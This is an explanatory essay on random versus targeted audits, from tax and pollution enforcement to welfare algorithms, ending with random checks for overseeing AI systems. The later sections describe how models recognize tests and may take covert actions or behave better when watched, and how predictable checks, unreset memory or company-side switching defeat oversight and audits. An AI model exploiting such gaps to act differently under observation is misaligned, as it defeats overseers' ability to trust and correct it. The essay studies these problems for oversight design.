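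Finally, a random draw of firms doesn't help if the inspector takes bribes. A violator who would lose 40 if reported, but keep a gain of 10 if not, would pay up to 50 for the inspector's silence. If the usual bribe is 15, a violator who meets an inspector loses only 5 overall. Deterring the firms would then take 667 inspections instead of 200. Raising the fine doesn't solve this, because it also raises the amount firms are willing to pay.

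The agency can instead treat its inspectors as players in another inspection game. If an inspector gains 15 from a bribe and would lose a job worth 135, a 10 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter corruption. The agency could therefore send a second inspector to 20 of the 200 firms, drawn at random after the first visits. This works only if the second inspector can find what the first one ignored and the firm can't bribe both. To make bribing both harder, the agency should also draw the second inspector by lot, shortly before the visit.

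## Do random audits work better than targeted ones?

According to the theory of inspections, people break fewer rules when an audit becomes more likely. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where officials could steal by charging the government for more materials or labour than they used. A project normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit, but a randomly chosen group of villages learned before building started that an audit was certain. Engineers then independently estimated the price and quantity of everything used in each road, and Olken compared their estimates with the official accounts.

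The share of spending that went missing was about 8 percentage points lower in villages that expected an audit. More than a quarter went missing in the other villages, so the threat of an audit prevented almost a third of the losses. But roughly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. An auditor can visit every project and still overlook padded bills, or find them and fail to get anyone punished. Olken also invited villagers to monitor the work. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, this reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials.

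Olken's experiment is strong evidence that the probability of an audit matters, but it doesn't test whether auditors should choose their targets at random, because randomization only decided which villages would be warned of an audit.

Brazil's federal government selects municipalities by lottery and sends auditors to check how they have spent federal money. Some of the towns that auditors visit have already been audited after an earlier draw, and chance determines which. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely. The sample covered 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*.

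This 8 per cent is a much smaller effect than Indonesia's 8 percentage points, but it measures the effect of having been audited, whereas Olken measured the effect of expecting an audit. The Brazilian comparison probably misses part of the deterrent effect, because every eligible mayor knows that the next draw might pick their town, which may make mayors in both groups steal less. The draw also makes it harder for a national government to send auditors only to towns that its opponents run, a benefit that corruption figures don't measure.

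### Auditors whom the polluter can't choose

An audit does little to deter violations if the auditor works for the violator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement in a two-year experiment. It covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, as the research funder 3ie explains, and 233 of them entered the new system. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

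1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool of money.
3. Independent agencies took their own measurements at randomly chosen plants and compared them with the auditors' reports.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the usual differences between plants.

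The experiment can't isolate the effect of random assignment, because the new system also introduced central payment of auditors and random rechecks for every plant. Separating these effects would have required more groups, such as plants that were randomly assigned auditors but still paid them directly. Comparing the first year with the second doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus either, since auditors and plants had a year by then to learn how the new system worked.

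The parts of the reform probably depended on each other. If the regulator had assigned auditors at random but never rechecked their work, an auditor could have saved the cost of a visit by inventing a reading. If it had paid auditors centrally but let plants choose them, a plant could still have chosen one known for leniency. The experiment therefore supports the reforms as a package, and an agency that copies only the random assignment shouldn't expect the same results.

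### Drawing both the inspector and the firm

China's "double random" inspections choose the firm and the inspector in separate random draws. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago dates their use on polluting firms to 2016. Choosing the firm at random makes it harder for an official to spare a friend's factory or harass a rival's, and choosing the inspector at random makes it harder for a factory to rely on a friendly one.

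Suppose a factory has a 20 per cent chance of an inspection, and one of the district's ten inspectors is a friend of the owner. If the friend can always arrange to take the case, the factory has no chance of an honest inspection. If the inspector is drawn at random, that chance is 18 per cent. But local governments run the draws for both firms and inspectors, so whoever keeps the list of firms could still leave a firm out.

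*Regulatory enforcement and corporate ESG performance* finds that China's random inspection system improved companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, with larger effects among heavy polluters and firms not owned by the state. The improvement also spread to other firms in the same industry or city, but not noticeably across a province.

An ESG measure is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of factory emissions, because it can depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Random inspections might improve a company's reports more than they reduce its emissions. The study also doesn't show what the second draw adds, or whether the same number of targeted inspections would have done more.

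### The case for letting inspectors choose

The four economists who exposed Gujarat's private auditors also tested its government inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which they worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at some plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, a result that favours discretion.

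The researchers suspected that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be the dirtiest. These might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. The researchers used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, then simulated other policies. Inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

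The experiment directly measured the weak effect of the extra inspections, but the threefold difference depends on the model. Even so, the regulator's choices worked better despite its poor information about pollution. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

The two Gujarat studies can be reconciled because they randomized different decisions. In the first, plants had been choosing their own auditors, and assigning auditors at random was part of the solution. In the second, a public regulator had been using useful knowledge to choose which plants to check, and selecting plants at random lost that knowledge.

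American workplace inspections give a similar result. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could not visit every dangerous workplace on its list, so it allocated some inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this randomization to compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not selected. An inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

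The researchers then used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces where it could expect the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. The two rules can select different workplaces, because an inspection may not make a dangerous workplace safer. Suppose one factory would have 40 injuries without an inspection and 39 with one, while another would have 20 without and 15 with. The second factory is safer, but an inspection there would prevent five times as many injuries.

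This argument for targeting depends on past random inspections, which let the researchers separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for choosing a workplace.

The largest reported gain from targeting comes from water pollution inspections. Federal and state agencies regulate more than 300,000 facilities under the American Clean Water Act but can inspect fewer than 10 per cent of them a year, according to Stanford News (2018). Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, predicted which facilities would fail an inspection from data such as their location, industry and inspection history. They estimated that sending inspectors to the riskiest facilities could detect more than seven times as many violations as current practice.

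An article by Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, describes the same study's result as a doubling. Both figures are right, because they describe different policies. The gain is sevenfold if inspectors can go wherever the model recommends, and about twofold if each state keeps its own inspection budget and every facility keeps some minimum chance of an inspection. The difference comes partly from that minimum chance, which keeps inspections unpredictable, and partly from the separate state budgets.

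These figures are also predictions. Nobody sent inspectors to the facilities the model picked, so the estimates are based on what earlier inspectors found at the places they chose to visit.

### Violations that nobody looks for

An agency learns only about the cases it chooses to inspect. If inspectors mostly visit restaurants, a model trained on their records will recommend more visits to restaurants. Human judgement makes the records harder to interpret. Inspectors may have visited a restaurant because of a tip that isn't in any database, and other restaurants with the same recorded features may be much cleaner.

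A field test can show how much this matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a model that predicts severe violations of hazardous waste rules. The model's training data covered only about 2 per cent of sites. From these data, its developers predicted that it would raise the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a severe violation, by 46 per cent. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports that the increase was 79 per cent when the developers compared the model's choices with the EPA's own in a national test.

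The bias in the data could just as easily have made the model look better than it was. The University of Chicago's Energy & Environment Lab, which worked on the project, says regulators were unconvinced until the field test, after which the EPA decided to use the approach nationwide. The test was a good way to choose between two targeting methods, but it couldn't show what was happening at sites that neither the model nor the EPA's staff would pick.

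A random sample can reveal violations that targeted audits miss. Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 returns and has staff for 100 audits. A model flags 100 returns, 40 of which contain violations. Of the 900 it doesn't flag, 90 also contain violations. If the office audits only the flagged returns, it finds violations in 40 per cent of them but never learns that it missed more than two-thirds of the returns with violations.

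The office could instead audit 80 of the flagged returns and 20 of the others, choosing both by lot. To estimate the total number of violations, it divides each violation it finds by the chance that the return had of being picked:

$$\hat V = \sum_{i\in A}\frac{v_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *A* is the set of audited returns, $v_i$ is 1 if return *i* contains a violation and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the return's chance of an audit. A flagged return had an 80 per cent chance, so each violation found in one counts as 1.25. An unflagged return had about a 2 per cent chance, so each violation found in one counts as 45. If the office finds 32 violations in flagged returns and 2 in unflagged ones, it estimates 40 + 90 = 130 violations, which is the true total.

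The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one year. A third violation among the 20 returns would raise it to 175. The table shows the trade-off, assuming that audits find every violation. The typical error is the standard deviation.

| Audits | Violations found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged returns | 40 | No estimate for the other 900 |
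| 80 flagged, 20 others | 34 | 60 |
| 50 flagged, 50 others | 25 | 37 |
| 100 drawn from all returns | 13 | 32 |

A random sample is easier to justify in a big agency. Suppose an office with 100,000 returns and 10,000 audits also gave a fifth of its audits to the group that looks safe. It would find 3,400 violations instead of 4,000, and its estimate of total violations would typically be off by about 600 out of 13,000, or less than 5 per cent.

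The random sample also helps an agency interpret changes. If the hit rate among flagged returns falls next year, people may have become more honest, or they may have learned how to avoid being flagged. These explanations call for opposite responses, and the agency can't distinguish them by auditing only flagged returns.

The weighting works only if every return had some known chance of an audit. If the office never audits farmers, it cannot work out their violations from everyone else's returns.

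### A random sample of American taxpayers

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns through its National Research Program, in addition to its ordinary audits of returns that look suspicious. Before drawing the sample, it sorts returns by characteristics such as whether the taxpayer is self-employed. It uses the results to estimate part of the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time.

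Random audits can miss errors too. *Tax Gap* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, about 15 per cent of the tax due. Examiners doing random audits found enough errors to imply that individuals underreported $145 billion a year, but the IRS raised that figure to $278 billion after estimating what the examiners had failed to detect. If the adjustment is right, they missed almost half of the underreported amount. GAO criticized the IRS for not investigating why, which is a serious omission given the size of the adjustment.

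Random audits also burden people who have given no cause for suspicion. Congress held a hearing about this in 1995, when the IRS was planning a new round of the programme's predecessor. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024) describes a strong view at the hearing that the people audited were bearing the burden of research that benefited everyone. Proposals included compensating them and waiving any tax, interest and penalties the audits turned up. The IRS dropped the planned round later that year.

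Compensation seems better than waivers. A waiver would not help an honest taxpayer, who has nothing to waive, but would greatly benefit someone who owes $50,000. Waivers would also remove the deterrent effect of the random audits.

The IRS has been testing a different way to reduce the cost, which is to have AI choose the research sample so that fewer audits go to accurate returns. The estimates stay unbiased if the IRS corrects for each return's chance of selection. GAO found in 2024 that the IRS had not fully documented its models, including how it set the risk levels they use. The IRS had completed much of this documentation by August 2025, but officials said in May 2025 that they had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities.

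*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), by Peter Henderson and colleagues, combines the research audits with the ordinary ones so that the IRS can collect unpaid tax this year and also keep an accurate estimate of how much goes unpaid. A model predicts how much tax each audit would recover. Returns with high predictions get a better chance of an audit, but others keep some chance, so the agency can weight the results as in the example above.

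On masked data from real IRS audits, this method recovered about as much money as methods designed mainly to collect it, and its population estimate was unbiased. Its estimates varied more between samples, though the agency can choose how much revenue to trade for precision. Methods that put more weight on revenue also tended to audit fewer people with accurate returns. Targeting can therefore spare some honest taxpayers an audit, and random sampling loses part of that benefit.

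### Unequal audits from a race-blind rule

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. According to Stanford HAI (2023), they analysed more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. Because the IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, they estimated it from information such as names and places of residence, which is one reason the result is a range.

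Much of the disparity occurred among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low incomes. Ordinary audit records can't show whether the audits simply followed the errors, because they contain no information about the errors of people the IRS never audited. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* explains that the researchers therefore built a risk model from random audits of people who claimed the credit, which let them simulate whom the IRS would audit if it pursued different goals.

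"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that choosing audits to detect the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. The gap between Black and other taxpayers' audit rates grew when the simulated audits were chosen to minimize the number that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax.

An agency that tries to avoid audits that find no error will favour small, likely errors over large, uncertain ones. Suppose one return has a 90 per cent chance of containing a $1,000 error and another has a 40 per cent chance of containing a $10,000 error. The agency would pick the first, although auditing the second would recover more tax on average ($4,000 instead of $900). Aiming to recover the most tax could therefore reduce the disparity and bring in more money, while purely random audits would not do both.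 The random sample allowed researchers to discover this.

### Random tax audits in 2026

The IRS is adding AI systems while losing audit staff. It had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over roughly the same period, Congress took back most of the extra enforcement money it had approved in 2022. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in September 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

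Holtzblatt (2026), in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, told a House subcommittee that the IRS audit rate for individual returns had already fallen from 1 per cent for 2010 to 0.3 per cent for 2020. At that rate, audits alone would deter only people who stood to lose more than 300 times what they gained by cheating. Most wage-earners report their wages correctly anyway, because employers send the same figures to the IRS and withhold the tax.

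These cuts also affect the models. Government Executive (2026) reports GAO's warning that fewer audits will leave the IRS with less data to train new models or adjust old ones. One official told GAO that the IRS might stop using a model that prioritizes returns for audit, because it might no longer have enough staff to audit them. The IRS's research unit, which works on the tax gap estimates, lost 63 employees who had spent at least part of their time on AI.

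It is unclear how many random audits the IRS will keep doing. In August 2025, it finalized a memo on how it draws the annual sample, but it has had far fewer auditors since then. A manager short of staff will be tempted to cut the random sample first, since auditing a suspicious return is more likely to bring in money. The loss would be hard to notice at first, because total tax payments can keep rising even if more people cheat. They rose by 13.2 per cent between the 2023 and 2025 fiscal years.

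A tax deduction for overtime pay, which took effect for 2025, shows why the sample is still needed. By mid-April 2026, 25 million filers had claimed it. Holtzblatt considers this far too many, given the Tax Policy Center's estimate that 9 per cent of tax units would benefit. Some people may have misunderstood the complicated rules, and others may have cheated. Employers didn't have to report overtime separately for the first year, so the IRS has little to check the claims against. Because tax gap studies take years to appear, Holtzblatt expects Congress won't have reliable compliance data before the deduction expires at the end of 2028.

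### Amsterdam's abandoned model

Amsterdam spent years trying to target welfare investigations fairly. The city built a model called Smart Check to help staff decide which benefit applications to investigate. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical review. When tests showed that the model was biased, the city revised it. But some biases, including one against women, appeared in a live pilot, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the case. The city stopped using Smart Check in September 2023.

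*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes how the city followed the recommended practices and still found its system neither fair nor effective. The article came from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. It was written after the city released several versions of the model and data on real applicants.

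To judge such a model, a city has to decide what to compare it with. The register describes Smart Check as help for caseworkers, so the city could compare it with the caseworkers' own choices. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes it as an alternative to reviewing applications at random, which suggests comparing it with random selection. Random selection is the more demanding test of fairness because it gives innocent men and women the same chance of being investigated.

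Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and 50 applications from each group contain serious errors. The city can investigate 100 applications. The table compares a random draw with two imaginary models, both biased against women.

| How the city chooses | Errors found | Innocent women investigated | Innocent men investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| By a biased model that finds more errors | 20 | 50 | 30 |
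| By a biased model that finds no more errors than a draw | 10 | 56 | 34 |

The city faces a dilemma with the first model, which finds twice as many errors as a random draw and bothers fewer innocent people overall, but more innocent women. The second is no better than a draw at finding errors and worse for women, so the city has no reason to use it. Amsterdam's verdict suggests that Smart Check was closer to the second model, although a city can be disappointed with a model that still finds more errors than a draw would.

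Caseworkers should have to pass the same test. Abandoning a biased model doesn't make an office fair if its staff share the bias, and Smart Check was trained on the city staff's own past investigations. Caseworkers' hunches are harder to examine than a program, which auditors can rerun on the same applications with the applicant's sex changed.

A city cannot avoid the question of fairness just by offering people an appeal. The Max Planck study found that benefit recipients distrusted AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly. Selecting applicants for investigation at random avoids the suspicion that somebody has singled them out, but an investigation is still intrusive, and most of the people selected will have done nothing wrong.

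A city could test this by giving investigators a mix of applications chosen by the model, by caseworkers and by lot. Investigators shouldn't know how each application was chosen, because someone who expects to find fraud may search harder. The random group would show how common errors are among men and women, and the other two groups would show whether the model or the caseworkers do better than chance.

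Such a test has to be fairly large. If investigations find errors in 10 per cent of randomly drawn cases and 20 per cent of cases chosen by the model, the city needs about 200 investigations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A pilot with 30 cases in each group could easily rank the three methods in the wrong order.

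## How can random checks be used to oversee AI systems?

A welfare investigator who checks a randomly drawn application can usually find out whether it is correct. Someone overseeing an AI system may not be able to tell whether its output is correct, because the system can be faster or more capable than they are. Random questions can sometimes make up for this, and the clearest example is a test of arithmetic.

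### Checking a product without computing it

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables that each have 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion multiplications with the standard method. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the result with far less computation.

Suppose a powerful computer reports that *A* times *B* equals *C*. In the original version of the test, according to *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018), the checker draws a random vector *r*, a column of zeros and ones. The checker works out *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares this with *Cr*. If *C* is right, the two always match. Here is a case where it is wrong:

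$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}$$

The 13 should be a 12. The checker is equally likely to draw any of four vectors, and two of them reveal the error.

| *r* | *A(Br)* | *Cr* | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Yes |
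| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Yes |

An error never has more than an even chance of surviving, however large the tables are. Let *D* be the difference between *AB* and *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one entry $D_{jk}$ that isn't zero. The test misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including

$$(Dr)_j = D_{jk}\,r_k + \sum_{i\ne k} D_{ji}\,r_i$$

Suppose the checker has drawn every number in $r$ except $r_k$. Changing $r_k$ from 0 to 1 changes entry $j$ of $Dr$ by $D_{jk}$, which is not zero, so at most one of the two values can make that entry zero. Each round therefore misses an error at most half the time, and twenty rounds with fresh vectors miss it less than once in a million times. For the large tables, the twenty rounds take about six billion multiplications, less than 1 per cent of the original work.

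The check works only if the computer can't predict the vector. If it can predict that the checker will use (1, 1), it can report a top row of 5 and 5 instead of 4 and 6. Both rows add up to 10, so the wrong answer passes however many times the checker repeats the test with that vector. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a version that freezes the product before drawing the vector. Later steps can use only the frozen product, so that a system can't pass the test with one product and then use another.

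The test has practical limits too. *Maverick* (2026) explains that the test saves no work when a matrix multiplies a single vector, which is most of what a chatbot does when it writes one word at a time for one user. The checker also needs access to the tables, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a company's sealed record of its secret model isn't enough by itself.

### Why the questions have to be random

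Freivalds' test is a simple example of an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weaker verifier. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, while a dishonest one has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In AI oversight, the prover would be the AI system and the verifier a person or a weaker model.

If the verifier follows a fixed script, the prover can work out the whole conversation in advance and write it down, so asking questions proves nothing that a written proof couldn't. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* calls interactive proofs with such a verifier "just a cumbersome way of defining the class NP", the problems whose yes answers have short proofs that are easy to check. With random questions, a verifier can check claims about every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount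 of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP.

For example, a prover might claim that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points could turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels, shows the result to the prover and asks which network it came from. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same, it can only guess and will be right half the time.

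The verifier's coin tosses don't always have to stay secret. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any problem with an interactive proof also has one in which the prover sees each toss as soon as it happens. But the prover still must not be able to predict the tosses, so an AI system should have to commit to its work before the overseer decides which parts to check.

### What real tasks lack

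The classical theory assumes that a task has an exact mathematical definition. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this assumption fails for tasks such as drafting a legal contract, where a clause is right only if a competent person would judge it so. The verifier can ask an expert about some clauses but can't inspect how the expert judges them and write that as equations.

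No interactive proof can work efficiently for every task of this kind. If the final result depends on thousands of separate judgements all being right, the verifier may have to check every one. Random checks are enough if the task is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements wouldn't change the result. Suppose changing up to 5 per cent of the judgements wouldn't change it. The result can then be false only if more than 5 per cent of the judgements are false, and 59 random checks have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one.

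Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn isn't worth much. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works for a question like whether most of a contract's 1,000 clauses are well drafted. It doesn't help much in finding out whether any clause lets the other side cancel without notice, because 59 random checks would find a single such clause only 6 per cent of the time. Many questions about AI safety are of this second type.

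A different proposal, debate, has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that a fixed amount of human judgement can be enough to check even very long computations. But the proof requires one honest debater and a record of the computation that people could in principle check. Chen and colleagues doubt that overseers can count on this, especially when they don't know whether they can trust any of their AI systems.

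*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) has the overseer reset the AI system instead of relying on an honest debater. The overseer saves the system's state, asks a random question, restores the saved state and asks another. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it no longer has a record of the first question.

In the largest experiment, the verifier needed about 76 judgements instead of 67 million. The judge was a simple program that recognizes handwritten digits, so the experiment measured how many judgements and how much running time the method needs but didn't test it with human judges. The verifier saved running time only on tasks with more than about seven million judgements, but it would save time on much smaller tasks if each judgement took an expert ten minutes. The guarantee fails if the system can store information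 somewhere the overseer doesn't reset, as an AI agent with internet access might.

### Human reviewers

Most organizations use a simpler method, in which people review a random sample of an automated system's decisions. Suppose a model decides a million insurance claims a month and gets one in 1,000 badly wrong, harming 1,000 customers. Reviewers who check 500 random decisions have only a 39 per cent chance of seeing any of these errors.

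Even that assumes that reviewers recognize every error they see. A reviewer who first sees the model's decision and a fluent explanation may simply agree. If reviewers accept four out of five wrong decisions, the chance of finding an error in 500 reviews falls below 10 per cent. The company could go a year without finding one and conclude that the model is safe.

An organization can measure how much reviewers defer to a model by planting cases where it knows the model's answer is wrong. Airports test screeners in a similar way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, they probably miss most of the real ones too. But planted errors have to look like real ones, which is difficult if nobody knows what the model's worst errors look like. The organization could also randomly choose some reviewers to make their own decision before seeing the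 model's. The difference between their final decisions and those of the other reviewers shows how much seeing the model's answer first influences people.

More checks don't always make a review more reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a reviewer with limited effort who uses Freivalds' test to check a language model's work. In its example, the review meets the required standard only with exactly five rounds of the test. With four, the risk of accepting a wrong answer is too high, and with six or more, a correct answer fails too often.

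### Companies that recognize the auditor

An outside auditor usually queries a company's model without seeing inside it. The company may give the auditor different answers than it gives its customers. Volkswagen did the equivalent with diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) gives an example from Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then run the same searches and deleted the ads it found. Japan didn't impose the advertiser checks that Meta feared, and Meta's documents describe adding the tactic to a "general global playbook", according to Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted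 the report. Meta replied that any removals came from genuine enforcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Deleting scam ads protects some people, but once Meta had cleaned up the results of those searches, regulators could no longer use them to judge how common scams were elsewhere.

A company needs to change very few answers to pass a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor asks a lender's model about 200 men and 200 women and allows a gap of 5 percentage points between their approval rates. If the real gap is 6 points, the lender can pass by changing two answers, since each one closes the gap by half a point. In general, Godinot and colleagues show that the company has to change at least

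$$m = (|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers, rounded up, where *d* is the real gap, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed gap and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group.

A company can answer an audit honestly and then switch models. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) calls an audit manipulation-proof if every model that would have given the same answers has nearly the same gap between groups. Ordinary random sampling doesn't guarantee this. If the auditor has asked about half of a group, the company can change its decisions about the other half and shift the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

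An auditor who knows what type of model a company uses can do better than random sampling. If a lender uses only an income cutoff and approves someone who earns $30,000, it must also approve everyone who earns more. But modern models can fit almost any pattern of answers, so an auditor may learn nothing about one person from the answer about another. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model can fit any data, no way of choosing the questions beats random sampling. They argue that regulators need access to more than a model's answers.

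Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room is left for cheating. In the worst case, a company can increase its gap after an audit of *B* people by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

where *N* is the number of people whose decisions it could usefully change and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and the audited model approves half of each. To favour men as much as possible, the lender would approve the 250 men it had rejected and reject the 250 women it had approved, so *N* is 500. An auditor who checks 100 of exactly these people still leaves room for a gap of 80 percentage points. In experiments with real models, which can't change every answer independently, the gaps were smaller than the theory allows, but larger audits still didn't eliminate them.

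These results assume that the company only has to keep the same answers to the questions in one audit. If the auditor returns at an unpredictable time with new questions and looks like an ordinary customer, the answers come from whatever model the company is then using. Regulators can't always do this, because current practice often requires them to give notice of an audit (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*).

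An auditor who has to give notice of an audit can still keep some information private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a company knows which answers the auditor would accept as plausible, it can always find a set of answers that looks both fair and honest. If the auditor has a private collection of cases with known correct answers, the company can't tell which lies would contradict those cases.

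In Godinot and colleagues' 2026 method, the company being audited has to answer a large set of questions and seal the answers. The auditor then draws some of the questions at random, using a cryptographic technique that keeps the company from learning which ones. A few of these are canaries, questions for which the auditor already knows what ordinary customers are told. The auditor can therefore detect whether the company has changed its answers to them.

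The researchers calculated how well this would work against a company that wants to hide half of its gap. With criminal-justice records, hiding half of a racial gap took 39 changed answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the new method. The new method also required the company to answer twice as many questions, so the share of false answers only doubled. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68 to 90 per cent. But in a set of online posts where the smaller group made up 8 per cent, the chance rose from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

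The method still requires the auditor to have some real customers' answers. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proposes having the company prove, without revealing the model, that the answers its clients received came from the certified model and met the fairness standard. This would address the switch directly, but it requires much more cooperation from the company.

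### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may also recognize a test without any help from its developer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two earlier Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11 to 2.3 per cent. Someone who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognizing tests.

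Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple detector to read the internal activity of six models. In each model, the detector could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This doesn't prove that the models used the information. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in *A Model Organism*, in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being in a test changed how often it took covert actions. A model may therefore behave better in a test than it does elsewhere.

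A random sample of ordinary conversations avoids much of this problem. The overseer can draw the sample after the conversations end, so they can't contain clues about which ones someone will read. The sample also shows how often a problem affects real users, whereas the failure rate in a test depends on the situations the testers invented.

Ordinary use may never include the situations that worry people most. If a model helps with a serious crime in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 1 per cent chance of including a case. Reading real conversations also invades users' privacy. Testers can instead ask the model directly for help with a serious crime, as often as they like. They can also put it in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, such as discovering that its developer plans to replace it.

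Developers can combine random checks with testing by building tests from randomly drawn conversations, with private details removed. If a model behaves worse in the original conversations than in tests on the same subjects, it may be recognizing the tests. Realistic tests make this comparison more informative, but developers still have to read enough real conversations to measure the difference.

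### Sampling chips and training runs

Governments that agree to limit AI development would need to know whether others were keeping to the agreement. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring the specialized chips that companies use to train large models. The plan has three parts:

1. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on.
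2. The developer keeps enough records to prove to inspectors which training run produced each snapshot.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock.

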